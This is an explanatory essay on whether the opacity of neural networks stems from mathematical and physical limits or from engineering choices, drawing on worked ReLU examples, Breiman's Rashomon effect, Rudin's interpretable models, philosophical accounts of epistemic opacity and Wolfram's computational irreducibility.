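# Is the opacity of neural networks fixed by physical and mathematical limits, or a result of engineering choices?

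## What it means to call a neural network opaque

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. An automatic process of training sets them, and a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight, and can also record every intermediate number on the way to a given output. Even so, people usually cannot say why the network gave that output and not another. Opacity, in the sense at issue here, is the lack of a usable explanation of why a network produces its outputs, even for someone with full access to its weights. (Companies also keep weights secret, but publication would cure that.)

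Some writers think this opacity follows from mathematics or physics, so no amount of work will remove it. Others attribute it to how engineers have chosen to build and train networks.

### Weights, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without the nonlinear function, many layers of neurons could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

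A neuron's output is a number called its activation. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and the trace is the record of every intermediate number in that run.

Most language models are transformers, a design that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the program appends to the text before running the network again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal computation. It describes a transformer as a series of layers that read from and add to the residual stream, a shared list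 of numbers at each token position. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, and blocks of ordinary neurons then transform the numbers at each position separately.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. It starts from random values and runs the network on examples. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks made this way are grown, not built, which is why their makers typically do not know how they perform a given task. The usual loss depends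 only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if a person could follow only one of them.

### One function, several networks

A very small network shows how much this can matter. Suppose the task is to take two numbers, x and y, and return the distance between them. Two hidden neurons are enough:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

For the input (5, 2), the first neuron computes 5 − 2 = 3 and keeps it. The second computes 2 − 5 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 3 + 0 = 3. (The one-variable version of this trick, which builds the absolute value of x from ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), appears in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks.)

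Besides tracing the computation, a person can explain it. One neuron measures how far x exceeds y, and the other measures how far y exceeds x. At most one of these can be positive, so their sum is the distance between x and y. This explanation is about as long as the trace, but it covers every pair of numbers. A person can use it to predict, without running the network, that swapping x and y or adding ten to both will not change the output.

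Now add two more hidden neurons. Both compute ReLU(x + y), and the output layer multiplies one by +7 and the other by −7. For the input (5, 2) the trace becomes:

| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x − y) | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| ReLU(y − x) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x + y) | 7 | +7 | 49 |
| ReLU(x + y) | 7 | −7 | −49 |

The output is still 3, and it will match the old output for every input because the new pair always cancels. But the trace is harder to read. Someone who looked for the important neurons by the size of their contributions would pick the two that together contribute nothing. Ablation, which interpretability researchers often use to test what a part of a network does by switching it off, could also mislead. Switching off only the neuron with weight +7 drops the output from 3 to −46, which makes that neuron seem vital to the calculation,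 even though switching off both neurons in the pair leaves the output unchanged.

So one function can have a clearer and a less clear implementation. Both networks have a loss of zero on this task, and gradient descent on the plain loss would have no reason to move from the cluttered one to the clean one. (Some training recipes add a penalty for large weights, which would count against the sevens.)

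Cancelling pairs of neurons, like the two added in the example, are a poor explanation for why large networks are hard to read. The pair in the example is easy to detect because both neurons have identical incoming weights, so anyone can merge them into one neuron with output weight 7 − 7 = 0 and delete it. Exact redundancy is also rare. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and a smooth function in place of ReLU, and describes the weight settings with redundant neurons as a vanishing minority of all settings.

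The weights of any ReLU network can be changed without changing the function it computes. As *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains, one can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, or divide a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) adds that some networks allow further changes of this kind, and its experiments on untrained networks suggest that these are more common in deeper networks and rarer in wider ones. A single weight therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, though this doesn't make the network as a whole unreadable.

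A more troublesome case is a network that reaches the same answers by a different method. Consider

output = 2·ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(y)

For (5, 2) this gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, and for (2, 5) it gives 0 − 2 + 5 = 3. It agrees with the original on every pair of non-negative numbers, so no test using only such numbers could distinguish the two. For (−3, −5), however, it returns 4, when the distance is 2. Barez and colleagues point out that two large models can likewise behave identically on a test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. This is one practical reason for wanting an explanation of how a network works internally as well as a record of its answers.

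A network's inner workings can also have more than one explanation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour of a network, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. If reproducing the output is the only test, the four-neuron network above has two circuits for distance: the useful pair alone, and all four neurons together. We can choose between them by preferring the smaller circuit, but that adds a criterion beyond matching the outputs.

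### Why the trace is not an explanation

Getting from trace to explanation takes a moment's thought with two neurons, but it is much harder with a large network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token. A person who followed one operation a second, day and night, would need about 4,400 years for a single token and more than two million years for an answer of 500 tokens.

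The figure is rough. It leaves out a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues consider, the ratio of this part to the main term is the number of tokens in the text divided by twelve times the width of the residual stream. For a stream 8,000 numbers wide, the two would be equal at about 96,000 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model needs less work than its size suggests because each token passes through only a small subset of the network's blocks, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. That might save a reader a few thousand years, but the task would still be infeasible.

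Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test of transparency called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Large language models fail this test outright, as do many models with a reputation for clarity. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with a billion endpoints reaches any one of them in about thirty yes-or-no tests, so a person could easily follow a single prediction but could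 not take in the whole tree.

Simulatability is too strict a test for the dispute over opacity, though, because it focuses on whether someone can follow the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that every network comes with what they call a straightforward explanation of each output, the trace, which even amounts to a formal proof that the network produces that output from the given input. They deny that it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. In the two-neuron network, for example, the trace for (5, 2) proves only that the output for that input is 3, whereas the two-case argument about which number is larger establishes the output for every input.

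Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a good enough explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on how many inputs the explanation has to cover. They also note that being short is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it and no easier to understand. They want an explanation in terms of the features the network has learned. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular combination of many neurons). The features happen to match individual neurons in the distance network, but they mostly do not in large networks, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

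Both sides can therefore agree that the arithmetic is fully open to inspection, but they disagree about whether it can be explained in a compact, usable way.

### Four questions that come apart

Even that disagreement covers several questions, and an answer to one of them often passes for an answer to another.

A network may have no short explanation. If someone trains a network to return random labels for a million photographs, the labels follow no pattern, so an accurate account of them will be about as long as the list of labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope to find short explanations for networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs absent from training. Such a network must have learned regularities, which allow a shorter description. This argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how short the description will be. A network that can name the capital of every country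 has to store the capitals somewhere, so a complete explanation of it has to include the list.

An explanation can exist and still be impractical to find. The product of two very large prime numbers has a short explanation, the two primes, which anyone can check with one multiplication. Yet nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that neural networks may likewise have concise explanations that are hard to find.

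A network might also be opaque because its explanation, even if short and already found, rests on concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to the network's computation and has no effective translation into human terms. They conjecture that important alien concepts are few or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for it, and that mechanistic interpretability would be in serious trouble if it were false.

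Finally, one can ask whether a different network with the same ability would have a better explanation. For the four-neuron network, the answer is plainly yes. Having the same ability is a looser requirement than computing the same function, since two chess programs can be equally strong and choose different moves. A readable replacement would therefore have to perform as well as the unreadable network, but it would not have to match its every output.

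Opacity is fundamental if no change in design, method or effort could remove it, and contingent if such a change would reduce it. To establish that opacity is fundamental, a proof would have to cover every network with a given ability. Proving that one network has no short explanation is not enough, because another network might do the same work and have one. Similarly, a readable network for subtraction is little evidence that there could be a readable one for translation or programming. A network's opacity might also be largely contingent, with a remainder that no redesign could remove.

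There are four main candidates for a fundamental limit. The first is computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome cannot be found appreciably faster than by running every step. If forward passes are like that, no summary could fully replace a record of every step. The second is a limit on compression, because an exact explanation of a function cannot be shorter than the shortest program that computes it, a length known as the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The third is computational hardness, since every method of finding a short explanation might take an impractical amount of time. The fourth is the physics of chips. Moving numbers between memory and processor takes time and energy, so a readable design that suits the hardware badly might be too expensive to train at full size.

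Opacity may instead result from choices about architecture, training, hardware and research spending, as Barez and colleagues argue. They describe the present shortcomings of mechanistic analysis, such as incomplete explanations and poor scaling to large models, as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", and they regard superposition as a result of permissive architecture that a different design could constrain. They support the first claim by noting that researchers are actively working on the problems, which is a reason for hope but does not show that the problems have solutions. The claim about superposition is easier to test, because engineers can build the different design and see what drawbacks it has.

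## How writers divided necessary from avoidable opacity, from 2001

The argument over whether a readable model could match an unreadable one predates today's language models. The statistician Breiman (2001) set out many of its terms in *Statistical Modeling*, which describes two cultures among people who learn from data. Members of one write down a model of how nature produced the data, then estimate its parameters. Members of the other, which Breiman favoured, treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well.

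Breiman thought simplicity and accuracy conflict, a problem he named after Occam. A single decision tree is easy to read, but it usually predicts less well than a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave them top marks for prediction and an F for interpretability.

He also described a Rashomon effect, in which many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from thirty, and many of those sets may predict an outcome almost equally well while implying that different variables matter.

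Breiman used the Rashomon effect against the first culture, since a good fit cannot identify the model that produced the data if many models fit. Later writers found another use for it. If many models are equally accurate, perhaps one of them is readable, in which case the conflict between simplicity and accuracy is only apparent. So people who see opacity as the price of performance can cite Breiman on Occam, and people who see it as a choice can cite him on Rashomon. (He was reporting what he had seen of the methods of 2001, and he proved neither side's conclusion.)

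### Opaque to whom?

Meanwhile, the philosopher Paul Humphreys was working on a similar problem in computer simulations. According to a 2026 post on Crooked Timber, a philosophy and politics blog, he realised about thirty years ago that debates over simulation were also relevant to neural networks, and that an inscrutable network might still be a useful source of knowledge.

His definitions became standard, and Boge and Grünke quote both in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

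Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to a knower, not as a property of the process alone. If every operation is relevant, a forward pass of 140 billion operations is essentially opaque to a human, but need not be to a creature that can read a billion operations a second. The definition also depends on what counts as relevant. Someone who has the two-case explanation of the distance network doesn't need most of the numbers in its trace. A better explanation could therefore end essential opacity without changing the process or the person.

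Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, sorted opacity by three sources: secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical skill, and the way learning algorithms operate at a useful scale. Burrell described the third as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. Facchini and Termine list the same three sources in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*.

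Opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill is clearly avoidable, because publication would end the secrecy and education would supply the skill. Neither affects an expert with full access to the weights. The mismatch between how a system computes and how people reason is harder to classify. We can't do much about how people reason, but engineers design the system. Whether they could build one that suits human reasoning and does the same work is still in dispute, and Burrell's classification doesn't settle it.

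### A short rule list and a pedestrian

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argued that algorithms are "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology". People build software for a purpose and make choices along the way, so others can ask what it is for, what it does and whether it does it well. Kroll added that existing power structures can turn a system into a black box, but that we can always understand it at a higher level, through its design and goals.

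This is a good answer to an official who says nobody can be held responsible for a computer's decision, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why a network gave a certain output. A description at Kroll's level could fit both a network that uses a robust method and one that relies on a shortcut.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more specific case in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she urged people to use interpretable models from the start. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An algorithm that searches for short rule lists produced this alternative, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person

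- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, put figures on a similar comparison using the same records. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

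The example is strong evidence that the courts did not need a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because the maker of COMPAS keeps the formula private, so outsiders can't tell how complicated it is. The task also left little room for a complex model to do better. About 45% of the people in the records reoffended within two years, so someone who always predicted "no" would have been right about 55% of the time.

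Rudin's general argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the extra loss we are willing to accept. Suppose every model in F is within some distance δ of a simple model in F. If the Rashomon set contains some model and everything within δ of it, then it must contain a simple model. A larger Rashomon set is more likely to meet this condition.

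The argument needs both conditions. A huge Rashomon set is no help if all the simple models lie outside it.

Noise in the data tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, though it does nothing to spread simple models through F. Suppose that, for a fraction p of cases, chance makes the recorded outcome the opposite of what the best possible rule predicts. A model that agrees with the best rule on a fraction a of cases (and errs independently of the noise) will then have a measured accuracy of

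a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + a(1 − 2p).

So noise multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2p. If p is 0.3, a crude rule that differs from the best one in 5% of cases loses only two percentage points of accuracy. If p is 0.01, it loses 4.9. Predicting arrests is much more like the first case, and detecting a person in a clear photograph is more like the second.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concluded that a quarter of a century of faster computers had shown that Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity does not hold in general. She suggested that by simple models he meant linear formulas and decision trees that nobody had fully optimised. Modern search methods can find much better small trees. She has a good case for tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of convictions.

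Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known reply about image recognition in a 2018 interview with *Wired*. He said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations. He argued that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

Hinton's argument carries some weight, because researchers spent decades writing rules for vision by hand, and trained networks then did far better. It counts heavily against a short rule stated in terms of pixels. A rule stated in terms of legs and heads is easy to write, but most of the work is in finding the legs and heads. Still, the failure to find a rule by hand doesn't tell us much about whether researchers could find readable models with as much data and computing as the unreadable ones took. Nobody found the successful networks by hand either. A usable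 explanation could also be much longer than what Hinton meant by simple rules.

Rudin's own example for images was a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, so it can show the similar-looking head or wing behind an answer. She reported accuracy close to that of standard networks. A person can read the comparison step, but ordinary hidden layers still determine what counts as similar, so the lower layers remain opaque.

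The Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well, surely holds for language, since networks trained from different random starting weights can do so. But this doesn't show that any of those models is readable. The only way to find out whether a good language model can be readable is to build one, and researchers have recently begun training language models to be readable.

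Complex models can be useful even when their input variables have clear meanings. Boge and Grünke describe a 2014 particle physics experiment in which Baldi and colleagues trained programs to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from those that left the same particles without one. Physicists usually give such programs derived quantities, such as a particle's mass, calculated from the energies and momenta of its decay products. Deep networks with five hidden layers, trained on 2.6 million examples, received only the basic measurements. They still significantly outperformed single-hidden-layer networks and decision-tree ensembles that also received the derived quantities. Boge and Grünke conclude that this greater success came with reduced insight into how the physical variables relate. However, the methods the deep networks outperformed were also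 fairly complex, and the experiment did not include a search for a short formula.

### What a demon could work out

Humphreys's definitions allow for a stronger notion of opacity, which Boge and Grünke define. They call a process fundamentally opaque if no knower of any kind, at any time, has all the relevant information about it.

They test for this with the demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a being like us but with vastly greater powers of calculation. Such a demon could read a program of any length and carry out every step, so neither an ordinary simulation nor the arithmetic of a neural network is fundamentally opaque. (Taken literally, their formula is too generous, because it replaces "cannot know" with "never knows". A network that someone trained, ran once and deleted would count as fundamentally opaque, although anyone could have studied it.)

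Boge and Grünke count opacity as contingent if the demon could overcome it. That includes far more than the opacity people could reduce with better design or more effort. If only a demon could explain a network, its opacity would still count as contingent, even though it would be permanent for us. The demon is also better at following the steps of a computation than at explaining them. Boge and Grünke acknowledge in a footnote that executing an algorithm need not bring immediate insight, though they expect it to give the demon an excellent basis for understanding.

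They separate contingent opacity into two kinds, one of which comes from complexity. The software that simulates collisions for ATLAS, a large experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, has around a million lines of code, too many for any one physicist to check. Physicists still understand much of it because they wrote each part for a reason, usually from a physical model, and they test the parts separately and together. About 250,000 lines of the code also come with some 70,000 lines of comments.

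The other kind of opacity comes from the method of training. Nobody writes the parts of a trained network, and its final weights contain no record of how training produced them. A demon with the starting weights and the data could replay the training, and people can study its general course. As an example, Boge and Grünke cite a 2017 study in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns and found two phases. The layers first gained information about the correct answer and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input that wasn't needed for the answer.

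That result has not held up as a general account of training. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) found that the second phase depended on the choice of nonlinear function and was mostly absent with ReLU, so a summary of how one small network learns may not apply to another.

Physicists most want to know which features of the data a finished network relies on. In 2018 Chang and colleagues studied this with simulated data about a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the collisions so that the measured mass no longer carried any information, then checked how well a network could still pick out the particle. Its score fell to about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a second version, where the particle interacted with matter in a lopsided way, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also removed a variable related to the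 angles at which the debris flew off.

So one or two familiar quantities could account for what a black box was doing. This is good evidence that an unreadable trace can be explained briefly, at least in part. But Chang and colleagues had designed the particles and knew which variables to try. They would have had to guess the variables for a real, unexpected signal.

Boge and Grünke call the remaining problem model-opacity. A network might flag a new phenomenon in data from a future collider without providing a theory of it, and they see no algorithm for getting from the network's output to the theory. They suspect that this opacity is fundamental, though they say they cannot settle the question. Even if they are right, this opacity concerns the physics, because someone could completely explain how the network sorts collisions and still not know why the collisions differ. Boge and Grünke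 also deny that any of these opacities is unique to machine learning.

### Size, training and purpose

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asked which features of a network make it opaque. He distinguished inference-opacity, where experts who inspect a network cannot say in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input, from training-opacity, where they cannot say how the training data produced the weights. He then took small models that most people find transparent and added the suspected causes of opacity one at a time.

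| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinear functions | No | No |
| Internal variables with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Training in small batches, where order matters | No | Yes |

Several of the negative answers are persuasive. ReLU works much like a tax threshold, and small decision trees are nonlinear but easy to read. An internal variable that combines others isn't necessarily hard to understand. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density.

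Søgaard also gives an argument for separating the two kinds of opacity. Training starts from random weights, and there is a tiny chance that these will exactly match the weights another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be identical and equally hard to understand, although one had never been trained. A perfect record of training would therefore not by itself explain how the finished network works.

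His claim about size is less convincing. He asks us to imagine a program that judges film reviews by adding up evidence from each word. We can say of a short review that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but in a long review there are too many relevant words to keep in mind. That is true of his example, but not of every large system. A network that computed the distances between a million separate pairs of numbers would need two million hidden neurons, but an explanation of how it handled one pair would cover them all. The ATLAS software is also large, and people understand it in parts. Size makes a system opaque when its parts have no common pattern or sensible grouping, or when nobody has found one.

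Adding one property at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Nonlinear functions may be harmless in a small tree but cause trouble in a large network whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Søgaard replies that many networks lack at least one of the five properties, and that he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. He offers it as a bold empirical hypothesis that no such model exists, which a single small network that resisted explanation would refute.

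If a network is opaque because of its size, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves like it. Søgaard describes a trade-off between how small such a model is and how faithful it is to the original. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. How far a model can shrink before it becomes wrong is partly a mathematical question, to which formal limits on the length of explanations are relevant. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanation to become harder as models grow, "perhaps intractably" so. This forecast is about the effort explanation will take, and it depends on whether methods of explanation also improve.

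Facchini and Termine reject the idea that some models are intrinsically more opaque than others. They argue that a model's opacity depends on who is using it and for what purpose. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a neural network more transparent than a set of written rules, because the network suggests how something built like a brain could do the job. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, similarly deny that neuroscientists face a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding when they use neural networks.

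Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity, which concerns how a system works, from link opacity, which concerns what we can learn from it about the phenomenon it models. They also identify a third form, semantic opacity. Sullivan goes further, arguing that the problem of opacity lies largely in linking a model to the phenomenon it represents, so scientists may gain understanding from a model without knowing its inner details.

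These distinctions explain why people can disagree about whether the same network is a black box. Once we fix the purpose, the answer isn't a matter of taste, because the network either has a usable explanation for that purpose or lacks one. For someone who wants to know why a network gave an output, the relevant kind of opacity is access opacity, and a well-tested link between the network and the world will not remove it.

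Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, asks whether Humphreys's definition explains why working scientists complain of opacity, and finds that it explains some of their complaints. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of what their models do. That lack looks contingent, at least until someone shows that no such descriptions exist, which gives researchers a reason to look for them in particular networks. Philosophers can now draw on some attempts to do this. In *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), Raleigh and Knoks cite studies of the circuits that small language models use to compare numbers and keep track of names, along with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels at which one can describe an information-processing system.

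## The argument from computational irreducibility, from 2002

Researchers lack good higher-level descriptions of most trained networks, possibly because none exist. Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s, and argued at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that many processes with very simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. He applied the idea to neural networks in 2024. If he is right about networks, much of their opacity is fundamental.

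### Two rules, one shortcut

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together in steps. In the simplest kind, a cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, explain the usual numbering, in which the binary form of a rule's number is its list of outcomes. The number 30 is 00011110 in binary, so rule 30 is:

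| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single 1 and endless 0s on both sides. The patterns around it are 001, 010 and 100, which all give 1, so the next row is 111. The patterns around that row, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001. Rule 90, under which a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1, starts from the same single cell:

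| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

We can calculate any cell of rule 90 from a formula, without computing the rows before it. In row n, only every second cell can be 1. If we number those cells from 0 to n, cell k is 1 exactly when the matching entry in Pascal's triangle is odd, which happens when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. A million has twenty binary digits, so we can find any cell in row one million with twenty comparisons. That row contains exactly 128 ones, because a million has seven 1s in binary and 2⁷ = 128.

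Nobody has found a comparable formula for rule 30, but parts of its pattern are predictable. From row 2 on, every row begins with 110, and the fourth digit alternates between 0 and 1, because the first four digits of a row depend only on the first four digits of the row before. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of computational reducibility and says that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

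A process is called irreducible if no method can find its outcome with appreciably less computation than running every step. Small reductions are always possible. For instance, a programmer could write a table that advances rule 30 two steps at a time. Wolfram allows for this "superficial" reducibility, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that nobody has clearly defined where it ends and real reducibility begins.

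Very little of this has been proved. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible. When Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. That rule is universal, which means that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can, including those that have no shortcut. The irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture, as is Wolfram's broader principle that almost any system with complex behaviour is as computationally sophisticated as any other. That principle is his reason for thinking that we cannot predict what such systems will do faster than they do it.

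### Solutions that happen to work

In his essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for the simplest systems that can learn. He began with an ordinary network of about a hundred parameters, trained to reproduce a function with sudden jumps. He then removed connections until each neuron took input from at most two others. This "mesh" network still learned the function. Its layout was simple enough for him to draw every intermediate value, but he found that the picture explained little about how the network worked.

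Next he got rid of continuous numbers. In what he calls a rule array, each cell at each step follows one of two automaton rules (rules 4 and 146, for example), and the pattern of choices serves as the weights. In training, the program repeatedly flips a random choice, runs the array, and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. One goal was a pattern that would die out after exactly 50 steps.

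Different runs reached this goal in different ways. Some solutions were simple, but most looked like complicated behaviour that happened to stop at the right time. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by placing one instance of the second rule in the right spot, but mutation usually didn't produce it. Another array learned a close version of the original function after 50,000 mutations, and again he could not identify a mechanism. He also trained a minimal transformer, which learned to continue a sine wave.

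He argues from these experiments that even very simple programs produce such a variety of complex behaviour that some of it will fit almost any goal, and training can find behaviour that fits. He says training doesn't favour behaviour that people can follow, so it will usually find typical behaviour, which is irreducible. He compares the result to a wall built from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those were the stones available. On this view, we can trace every step of a trained network, but we shouldn't expect a general narrative explanation of why the steps lead to the right answer.

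Wolfram also thinks that insisting on an explanation would make systems less capable, because an understandable system has to be reducible and so can't use the full power of computation. He doubts that machine learning could have had its recent successes under that constraint.

The experiments do not establish this much. Wolfram did not prove that any of his trained arrays was irreducible and says only that we can expect them to be. His evidence is that he looked at the arrays and saw no mechanism, but appearance is a poor guide to irreducibility. Rule 90 also produces a random-looking pattern when started from a random row, yet a version of the formula still works, because each cell is 1 or 0 according to whether a known set of starting cells contains an odd or even number of 1s.

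One of his own results also suggests that legibility depends partly on how one trains. When he started from a uniform array and always made the single best change, instead of a random one, training on a survival-time task arrived at a solution he describes as very "mechanical". (The same method got stuck when he tried it on the function with jumps, so it is not a general remedy.)

The essay also includes a small test of how readability affects size. Wolfram wrote two logical functions as formulas and translated them into arrays by ordinary engineering. With a diagram of the formula as a guide, he could see how these arrays worked, but they were considerably larger than the smallest possible arrays, and also larger than those he found by mutation. To show that readability limits capability, rather than just increasing size as it did here, he would need a task on which no readable system of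 a practical size performs as well as an unreadable one.

It is also unclear whether the tasks networks are good at require irreducible computation. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters that he trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the complex parts only vaguely right. He thinks machine learning generally fails at irreducible tasks, and succeeds at "human-like" ones because many different programs do them more or less correctly. But if many programs can do these tasks, some of them may be readable. Wolfram accepts that reducible solutions might exist, but replies that training ends up with irreducible ones even on very simple problems. His reply applies to training that aims only at doing the task well, and a different kind of training might find other solutions.

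### Agents and their surroundings

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied irreducibility instead to an advanced AI system acting in the world. The post starts from ecology, where researchers have argued that no simplified model can predict in detail how an invasive species or a change in climate will affect an ecosystem. It predicts the same for an AI agent and its environment. If so, the most efficient way to learn what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits will provide no shortcut.

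He accepts that coarse models can still make robust predictions, but only narrow ones. His example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring but doesn't predict many other traits. He cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, as a warning to interpretability researchers, and blames its failure on irreducibility.

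Several commenters found this unconvincing. One, Beth, said that if the argument worked, it would also show that people are unpredictable, yet we predict them all the time from their goals, habits and knowledge. Another objected that predictability comes in degrees. Ecology predicts badly in new conditions while chemistry predicts well, and sorting systems into reducible and irreducible hides that difference. He thought it hard to know in advance whether interpretability would be more like ecology or chemistry.

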